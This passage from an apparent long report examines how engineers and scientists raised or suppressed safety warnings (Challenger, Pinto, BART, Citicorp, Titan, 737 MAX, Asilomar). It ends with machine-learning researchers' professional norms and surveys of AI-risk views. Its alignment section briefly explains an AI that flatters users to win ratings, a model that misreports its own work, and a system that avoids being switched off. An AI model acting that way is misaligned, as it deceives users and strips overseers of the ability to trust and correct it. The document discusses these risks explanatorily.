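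In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because an undamaged flight often followed a damaged one and suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. In 1985, for example, Thiokol noted that the coldest launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage became so common that engineers saw it as normal behavior for the joint.

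### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might drop to 18°F overnight. That evening 34 people in three places joined a conference call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

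The Presidential Commission later took testimony from the people on the call. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, had explained that a cold O-ring would fill the gap more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data since October, and he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring at 75°F. Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself and said the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he had no other data.

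George Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have said the limit could delay the launch until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. The Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* reproduces a talk at MIT in which Boisjoly described the discussion a year later. As soon as someone muted the line, Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was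 listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly said afterward that he was too upset to remember the question.

### Who needed the numbers?

Asking an engineer for numbers is usually sensible, because intuitions about complicated machines are often wrong and a project that stopped for every bad feeling would never finish. But when the data are inconclusive, a demand for numbers favors whatever will happen if nobody can produce them.

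At an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were safe, so missing data counted against a launch. Boisjoly told the Commission that on this call the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that the boosters were unsafe. Lund said much the same: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He did not notice until days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

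No honest engineer could have met that standard. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's joints held, so a proof that the cold would make every joint fail would have been wrong, even though the launch killed seven people.

Better statistics might still have helped. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This pattern is easier to see after an accident, when people know which variable to look at, and Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place. The comparison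 also can't give the odds of a catastrophic leak at temperatures far below any earlier flight. But Boisjoly would have had a number, and the engineers might have won the argument under their profession's own rules.

Thiokol's earlier conduct also weakened its case. Aerossurance points out that the company was opposing this launch with the same data it had used to support earlier ones. Engineers value consistency, and NASA could reasonably ask what had changed. The forecast was much colder this time, but Thiokol had accepted so much damage before that it had trouble explaining why 53°F should be the limit.

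### What the management hat did

Mason's request may have worked like the reminders in Leavitt and colleagues' experiment on engineers who were also managers. When the Commission's chairman asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat, Lund talked instead about the burden of proof. He had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to fly, but that night he found himself looking for proof that the booster would fail. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so his answer doesn't rule out an effect of the request, and the two explanations could both be true. An engineer who lacks proof of safety has a reason to wait, while a manager may see a judgment call that someone has to make.

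By calling the choice a management decision, Mason also excluded the people who disagreed. Boisjoly was angry, but he accepted this fairly readily. He testified that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing from engineers, and that he saw no point in doing anything more. He had learned at several companies that engineers advise and managers decide, and that idea helped to end his resistance.

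### Schedules and lost information

Vaughan gives two other causes, both organizational. The first is what she calls the culture of production. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure annual funding from Congress, and it treated the shuttle as a routine vehicle while it was still experimental. Engineers and managers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. NASA stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was much less willing to stop them for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

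The other cause is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody is trying to conceal it. The engineers closest to the O-rings judged the damage acceptable, and each higher level of review relied on their analysis because it couldn't produce its own. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run independent tests.

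Some information was lost for ordinary reasons. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's top shuttle managers did not know about the launch constraint or its waivers. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer wrote a memo asking to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although his team was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but staff had already mistakenly marked the problem closed, five days before the launch.

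On the night of the call, Mulloy spoke to the program manager about the weather where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention Thiokol's objections, because he thought that Thiokol had resolved them and that they were a matter for his own level of management. The launch director later said that he would not have launched if he had known about them.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Commission blamed managers more directly than Vaughan does. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

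Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report made her expect "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." After going through 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she decided that what looked like rule violations had in fact followed NASA's rules. For example, the Commission thought a waiver meant that someone had ignored a requirement, but at NASA it was a formal procedure with its own review. She concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

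Vaughan's account better explains the years before the launch. Engineers also accepted the erosion, and not just because managers told them to. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if the joints met certain conditions. Boisjoly testified that tests of the backup seal had made him comfortable with flying at normal temperatures.

It is less convincing about the final hours. Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned Lund in a memo that a failure in this type of joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order." In October another Thiokol manager had begun a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" On the night of the decision, according to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching, before or after the reversal. Managers who overrule all their engineers to please a customer may sincerely believe the risk is small,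 but they have good reason to doubt it.

I think the evidence supports saying that the managers should have known about the danger, which is a very different accusation from saying that they knew. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice would be strange if he was knowingly risking astronauts' lives. But following the rules doesn't excuse the managers if the rules had stopped protecting anyone.

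### Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, NASA came to accept another recurring anomaly, which suggests that it had not fixed the causes of that disaster. Insulating foam had struck shuttles for years without destroying one. In 2003 a piece broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The damaged shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A few days after the accident, the program's manager held up a piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it was the cause.

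After Challenger, according to Vaughan, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, let engineers into higher-level reviews and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the safety staff at each NASA center still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts then reduced their numbers again, while the International Space Station gave NASA a new schedule to keep. When engineers worried about the foam strike on Columbia, the agency's hierarchy silenced them.

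The similarity between the Challenger and Columbia accidents is good evidence that replacing individuals was not enough, since the pattern returned after 17 years under different managers. It isn't fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Columbia investigation and its board used her book to compare the two accidents. We also can't tell from these accidents whether the pattern comes from the profession or the employer, since both involved similarly trained people at the same agency.

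### Why a near miss can be reassuring

NASA already had a warning about this kind of damage from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1988 another shuttle survived serious damage to its heat shield, and Big Think notes that the agency kept flying.

In the first study in Dillon and Tinsley's (2008) *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA staff and contractors judged a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

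In another experiment, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option after seeing data on past failures. Only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, according to the paper's electronic companion. That group was more likely to take the risk because the situation felt safer to them, though they didn't necessarily think failure had become less probable. This suggests that an engineer could quote the same failure rate for years and still become less worried about it.

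A run of safe outcomes should make people more confident, but often only slightly. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Suppose someone in 1981 thought the two figures were equally likely to be right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if management was. After those 24 flights, the person should have been only 56% confident in management's figure. Even 56% is too high, because the calculation ignores the damaged O-rings. The shuttle's final record was two losses in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

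How people see a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after events they saw as disasters that didn't happen, and more precautions after events they saw as disasters that almost happened. The hazards included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The April 1985 flight fits either description, because the backup O-ring worked but was the only part of the seal that did.

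No real lives were at stake in these experiments, and they measured the choices people made when told of a risk, not whether anyone reported one. They still resemble the Challenger case more closely than most studies of fraud do.

### The man who voted against recalling the Pinto

The engineers at Thiokol saw the danger and argued about it, but Dennis Gioia barely recognized the one he faced at Ford. He had an engineering degree and an MBA, had protested against the Vietnam War, and joined the company in 1972 hoping to make business more responsible from the inside. A year later he was in charge of coordinating its vehicle recalls. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992), Gioia tries to explain why he did not act on reports that Pintos were catching fire when hit from behind.

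Gioia was managing about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety, and had files on many other possible defects. To cope, he looked for problems that occurred often or had an obvious cause. The Pinto reports showed neither. Even a report with photographs of a car in which several people had died went into the file without any special mark.

Then he saw a burned Pinto at a company depot. He was so revolted that he put the case up for review, but he had little evidence. When colleagues asked for it, he recalls in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, he had to admit he "didn't have anything." Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

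Gioia's office later learned that Ford had crash-tested 11 vehicles before the Pinto went on sale, and that eight had suffered potentially catastrophic ruptures of the fuel tank. The other three had all been modified to protect the tank. The office compared the Pinto with its competitors and found it the worst of a bad group, but not by much. Gioia again voted against a recall. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, three years after Gioia left, when federal regulators declared them defective.

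Gioia explains his behavior as following a script, a mental routine for understanding and responding to a familiar situation. Following his script, he sorted reports by frequency and cause, with no step for asking whether a decision was ethical. He had also learned to suppress his emotions, because early in the job he had woken at night worrying that he had missed something. The burned car briefly interrupted the routine, but his colleagues applied the usual criteria and he went along with them.

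Gioia saw no strong ethical side to the decision while he held the job. He drove a Pinto himself and sold it to his sister, which is hard to explain if he secretly thought it was a firetrap. His story doesn't fit the common assumption that everyone involved made the kind of calculation found in Ford's notorious memo, which valued a human life at $200,000. But his account is limited because it is one man's memory of his own conduct, and he admits that it may look self-serving. He also remained convinced that he had made the right decision for several years after he began teaching the case.

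### The profession's part and the employer's part

Engineers accepted the O-ring damage partly because of habits they would take to any employer, such as trusting test data over a hunch and leaving decisions to whoever has the authority. These habits also made it harder to keep objecting.

Other causes depended on where the engineers worked. Engineers aren't trained to exclude engineers from a vote, mark an unsolved problem as closed in a database or keep a contractor's objection from the launch director. Gioia's case is also mainly about his employer. He writes that his identity at Ford became "much more corporate than individual", which describes identification with an organization rather than a profession. But most engineers would have found his demand for a clear pattern or a traceable cause reasonable.

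The profession's norms required numbers, while NASA and Thiokol determined who had to provide them. If those in favor of launching had been required to show it was safe, as was usual, the same norm would have kept Challenger on the ground. This is a reason to doubt that weakening engineers' attachment to data would make them safer. Settling who has the burden of proof before anyone is under pressure to launch would probably help more.

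Professional identity also partly explains the resistance. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against a launch that their biggest customer wanted, and the company had never made such a recommendation before. But about ten of them were in the room when their managers began to reverse it. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly says that two others spoke a few sentences and only he and Thompson kept arguing.

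## When have engineers and scientists raised the alarm about their own work?

Other professionals have taken warnings further than Boisjoly and Thompson did before the Challenger launch, bringing them to a board member, a regulator, a president or the readers of a scientific journal. Some lost their jobs and changed little, while others got a skyscraper repaired within three months or persuaded their field to postpone some experiments.

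### Three engineers on San Francisco's trains

In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART) was preparing to run trains under automatic control at up to 80 miles an hour. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger uses more than 40 documents to reconstruct how three BART employees came to distrust the control system. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had sent his superiors five memos since 1969. In one, he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer, also wrote memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, thought the supervision of installation and testing was unprofessional.

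Late in 1971 they took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Friedlander, who covered BART for an engineering magazine, reports that Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get management's attention and dreaded publicity. Helix went to the press anyway. The board sided with management by a large majority, and BART then identified the three and fired them in March 1972 without giving written reasons.

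Just before the board met, Bruder had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. Bruder was a member of the society and, according to *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, a licensed engineer. The society investigated, concluded that the three engineers had acted in the public interest and sent a report to the state senate. The legislature's inquiry and several other studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. In October 1972, three weeks after service began, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers.

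This support vindicated the engineers more than it protected them. BART's top managers refused to meet the society, which considered going to court for the three but never did. IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, went further in January 1975, when the engineers were suing BART. It urged the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so that firing an engineer for keeping that promise would break the contract. Such a ruling could have given the paramount duty some legal force even for engineers without a license.

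The court never decided the question, because the three settled for a reported $75,000. They needed the money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. *Professional Support for Safety-Conscious Whistleblowers* (1986) later recommended that engineering societies appoint ombudsmen to support members who report dangers.

### The engineer who reported himself

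William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for Citicorp's 59-story tower in Manhattan, which opened in 1977 on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of its corners. The next year he discovered that a wind hitting the building diagonally would put 40% more load on some of its braces. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, explains that the load on the bolts would rise by a larger percentage, because the building's weight offsets part of the wind's pull on each joint and stays the same however hard the wind blows. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight offsets 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is 160% more.

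LeMessurier's office had also accepted bolts in place of the stronger welds he had specified. He calculated a 1 in 16 chance each year of a storm strong enough to bring the tower down. The chance fell to 1 in 55 if the device that damped the tower's swaying kept working, but the device needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

He considered saying nothing, but within a week he had told the architect, lawyers, his insurers and the bank, and soon afterward city officials. Welders worked at night to reinforce more than 200 joints, and finished in October 1978. He later told his students that engineers owe society self-sacrifice in return for a license and public respect. His explanation of his own conduct is close to Davis's view of the profession, though it came years after the events. Leslie Robertson, the engineer who advised on the repairs, admired him but doubted that all engineers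 would do the same.

LeMessurier had advantages that most people in his position lack. He ran the firm, outside experts confirmed his fears, and he could offer the bank a repair estimated to cost $1 million. He risked his reputation and perhaps bankruptcy, but no manager could overrule him before the bank heard about the problem.

The bank told the public that engineers had assured it there was "no danger", and LeMessurier had supplied the new wind data used as a cover story. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, objects that officials drew up evacuation plans for 156 city blocks without telling the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid terrifying people. NSPE's ethics board later considered a very similar scenario. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern, but not that it justified keeping critical information from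 thousands of people in danger.

The secrecy lasted until 1995 and made LeMessurier's account hard to check. He said he learned about the bolts only in 1978, but Kremer quotes a senior colleague who remembered discussing the change with him before they approved it. According to Engineers Ireland, LeMessurier gave many lectures on the case without releasing his internal report or the wind tunnel tests. He also wrote that the tower had been certain to collapse by the end of the century. His own figure of 1 in 16 a year gives about a 76% chance of collapse over 22 years, even if the power failed in every severe storm.

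The danger may not have existed. In NIST's *Blown Away*, an engineer at the US standards agency describes how his team reassessed the building with modern methods, using data from a tower of similar proportions because the original tests were still confidential. They found that if the building was safe in head-on winds, it was safe in diagonal ones too, and the repairs were unnecessary. But it may not have been safe in head-on winds, because LeMessurier had also found that his team left out a standard safety margin when sizing the bolts, which could have weakened the joints in any wind. Even if the alarm was false, he was right to raise it on the evidence he had, since the repairs cost a few million dollars and a collapse could have killed thousands.

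Diane Hartley, an engineering undergraduate at Princeton, may have noticed the problem before LeMessurier did. She calculated that diagonal winds produced 42% more stress than head-on ones. "I was trying to figure out why I was wrong," she told Holland (2025), in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*. An engineer at LeMessurier's firm convinced her that her calculation was wrong, so she put the conversation in a footnote and handed in her thesis. Nobody knows whether her question reached LeMessurier.

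### The submersible Titan

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. More than five years earlier, David Lochridge, the director of marine operations at its owner, OceanGate, had inspected the company's first Titan hull. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention and said nobody should use the vessel until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day he argued for more tests of the hull in a two-hour meeting with the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Four days later, OceanGate fired him.

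Lochridge's job was to keep crew and clients safe, but he and Rush disagreed about who should judge the design. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes a recording of the meeting, in which Rush asked for confidence in senior management and said that signing off was "not everybody's job".

Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles such retaliation cases. OceanGate sued him, partly for giving OSHA confidential information. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. Its investigator emailed the Coast Guard, but the message never arrived, and Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. He withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because the legal battle had exhausted him and his wife. The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity because early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules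 or give up its Titanic dives.

More than 20 submersible professionals also signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice. He phoned its organizer about it, but the signatories had no power over him. An engineering director had more success in 2019, when he refused Rush's request to approve a Titanic dive because the hull seemed to be flexing too much. Rush scheduled more test dives, and a pilot then found a crack that led OceanGate to stop using that hull. The company had replaced it by 2023, but by then it had no director of engineering.

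Lochridge testified that it was "inevitable something was going to happen" (Michigan Public, 2025), but he said this after the implosion. In 2018 he had documented faults in a different hull and had a good argument for testing it before anyone dived in it. That was enough to justify a delay, whether or not he could prove an accident was coming.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to that failure. The plane still entered service with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.

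The committee also examined the Boeing employees who checked designs on behalf of the aviation regulator. They were supposed to think like regulators while working for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory and a former naval officer, told the head of the 737 program in an email that overworked staff were making mistakes and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane. He asked Boeing to stop production, but it did not. After the first 737 MAX crash, he wrote to the chief executive and the board.

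It remains unclear whether Pierson had identified a cause of the crashes. Ethiopian investigators suspected that a manufacturing fault had disabled the sensor in the second crash, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit it. Pierson had not warned about MCAS, though his warning looks prophetic because it came before both crashes.

### Scientists and the atomic bomb

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They knew what the weapon was for and roughly what it could do, but they were uncertain about the war and about what would happen once one country set the precedent of using such a bomb.

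Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where it moved slowly, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. It did not circulate at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the bomb. According to the physicist Edward Teller, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought it improper for scientists to use their prestige to influence a political decision. Both Oppenheimer and Szilard based their positions on a view of what a scientist should be.

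Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. He had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build one first. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls agreeing not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure ended his own part in the work without warning anyone. He thought most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use what they built. Rotblat later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

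### Biologists who stopped before any harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned him in 1971 to object. After consulting colleagues, Berg postponed the experiment.

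In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter with the backing of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

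Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more hazardous. Regulators relaxed many of these rules over the following years, as evidence accumulated and the feared outbreaks did not happen. Some biologists came to consider the pause an overreaction, though nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small.

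### Who could act on the warning?

The table compares the people who gave warnings by what they knew, the role they spoke from and who supported them at the time.

| Who warned | What they knew | Role they spoke from | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART engineers | An unreliable system | Staff acting for the public | A board member, then a professional society |
| LeMessurier | A calculated defect and a repair | Engineer responsible for the design | Outside experts, then the owner |
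| Lochridge | Documented faults and an untested hull | Head of crew safety | Little inside the company |
| Pierson | Strain and mistakes in a factory | Manager and former officer | Little inside the company |
| Szilard's group | A weapon's power, but not the effects of using it | Scientists who had worked on it | Colleagues, but not superiors |
| Berg's group | A possible hazard with almost no data | Researchers in the field | A national academy |

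Most of these people appealed to their responsibility for a particular piece of work, not only to their membership in a profession. LeMessurier had designed the tower, and Szilard's group had helped make the bomb possible. An engineer who notices a danger in someone else's project might therefore be less likely to raise the alarm.

A group is harder to dismiss than a lone critic, and its members can check one another's reasoning. But Szilard had 69 cosigners and the submersible experts had more than 20, and neither group got what it asked for. The biologists succeeded largely because they and their readers ran the experiments themselves, so they needed cooperation from colleagues rather than permission from a superior. LeMessurier came forward alone, but the bank quickly agreed to act on his warning.

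The kind of danger also affects what people can ask for when they raise an alarm. Someone who finds a defect in a joint or a hull can propose a repair or a test. With a speculative danger, there may be nothing to repair, and demanding proof would mean waiting for the harm. Berg's group dealt with this by asking for a limited, temporary pause and a meeting to decide what to do next. The pause required fairly little sacrifice, since few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone was making money from it. A pause would be much harder to arrange among companies competing to sell a product.

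### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Suppose 100 engineers each warn their managers about a lethal defect. The managers quietly fix 80 of the defects and ignore 20, ten of which cause disasters. From those ten disasters alone, it would seem that managers always ignore warnings, even though 80 of the 100 warnings worked.

Ordinary reports are also much less dramatic. James and Plumb, in *Whistleblowing – Avoiding the Hazards*, describe 1,000 cases from the advice line of a British whistleblowing charity. The callers had raised their concerns 1,514 times, 82% of the time inside their organization and only ten times with the media. 44% of callers had spoken up only once, and 22 callers had done so four or more times. About three-quarters said their employer had ignored them. This sample is biased too, because people whose employers listened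 had less reason to call.

False alarms are missing from the record for a different reason: nobody writes a case study about an engineer who delayed a launch over a seal that would have held. The Citicorp repairs may have been a response to a false alarm, but they became famous as a response to a true one, decades before anyone published a serious challenge to that account.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who say nothing. Without knowing how they saw their profession, we can't tell whether those who spoke up had stronger professional identities or just more power, better evidence or less to lose. The same person can also speak up about one risk and stay silent about another. Kremer reports that in 1996 LeMessurier told an MIT audience that he knew of an important fifty-story building that was likely to collapse, and that he would not identify it.

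## How do machine learning researchers see their profession and the risk of misaligned AI?

Machine learning researchers have much less of an established profession to appeal to than the BART engineers had. Nobody needs a license to train an AI model, no board can ban a researcher from the work, and the codes of ethics are voluntary. In surveys, most researchers give at least a small chance to advanced AI ending in disaster, but they disagree widely about how large that chance is. In interviews, many AI developers describe harm as somebody else's responsibility.

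### A field without a license

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and most work for companies, which owe their main duties to shareholders. They may never meet the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long history of debate about what a good doctor does, tested ways of turning principles into everyday practice, and boards that can bar doctors from practising.

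The two largest professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, have codes of ethics. *Whistleblowing in Software Engineering* (Hunt, 2024) points out that the ACM's code advises software professionals to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act to reduce a risk of harm. This is close to engineers' duty to hold public safety paramount. But the harshest penalty either association can impose is expulsion, and an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt cites research in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of studies across occupations found that codes made a difference only where organizations enforced them and built them into their culture.

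AI developers are unlicensed, unlike doctors, but so are most American engineers. Engineers differ from AI developers mainly in what they have learned to expect of themselves. A rocket engineer probably has an engineering degree and has at least heard that public safety comes first, while AI developers come from several disciplines with different histories and obligations. Davis's argument for a shared commitment to public safety therefore helps AI developers less, because they have little reason to expect one another to refuse dangerous work.

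Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. The field has mostly tried to change its own habits instead. Leading conferences, for example, began asking authors to describe the social impact of their work. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) says that many authors treat these statements as a formality or write mainly about benefits.

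Markus and colleagues also used a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49% of those sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The overall share of such sentences showed no clear trend, so this increase doesn't show that the field pays more attention to these topics. Only 8% of the computer scientists' papers centered on a social question, even under a definition broad enough to include medical applications.

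### Scientist, engineer or safety researcher?

Someone who trains language models may think of herself as a scientist, a product engineer or a safety researcher. Suppose she finds that a model occasionally misreports what it has done. As a scientist, she might want to reproduce the result before telling anyone. As a product engineer, she might ask whether customers will notice and whether the team can fix it before launch. If she is a safety researcher, her colleagues expect her to treat it as a possible sign of a more serious problem.

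Leavitt and colleagues found that engineer-managers' judgments depended on which job they had in mind. If machine learning researchers are similar, a survey of how strongly they identify with "their profession" will be hard to interpret unless respondents also say which profession they mean.

Having safety specialists could also make everyone else less watchful. An engineer on the product team may see the same false account and assume the safety team already knows about it.

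### What alignment risk means

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing the systems' behavior line by line, and the measure may not capture what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." For example, an assistant trained to earn high ratings from customers may learn to flatter them.

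A company can retrain an assistant that flatters people, but a catastrophe would require a much more capable system that acts on its own and resists correction. People who think this could happen often cite instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid that. Researchers disagree about whether real systems will behave this way and whether developers would notice in time.

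### What researchers say about the risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the usual baseline for researchers' views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, who could answer in their own words. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked a much smaller group how well they knew the ideas behind concern about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from a panel of AI experts who make regular forecasts.

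| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals (15% of those contacted) | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (about 4% of those invited) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control |
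| Field, published 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students (about 10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on a forecasting panel | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

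Grace and colleagues gave respondents different versions of their extinction question. The version closest to alignment risk asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the version about AI advances in general. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Respondents received the versions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. They also favor round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small change in opinion can double the median.

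The averages were higher than the medians, at 16% for the general version and 19% for the version about control, because a minority gave very high answers. Some researchers think disaster is quite likely and others think it is close to impossible, which the median of 5% doesn't show.

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about Russell's argument. Of these, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher with these views can take alignment risk seriously and still leave the work to others.

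### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, argues that the 5% figure did not arise because people who were already worried were more likely to respond, though this could easily happen in a survey that 85% of people ignore. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

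This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't drive the result, but it doesn't cover informed skeptics who refused to take part. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected to the survey's focus on existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Refusals like his would have to be very common to change the result much. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. Suppose everyone in that 10% would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The share of researchers who put that chance at 5% or more would then fall from about 58% to about 53%.

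### What comes to mind first

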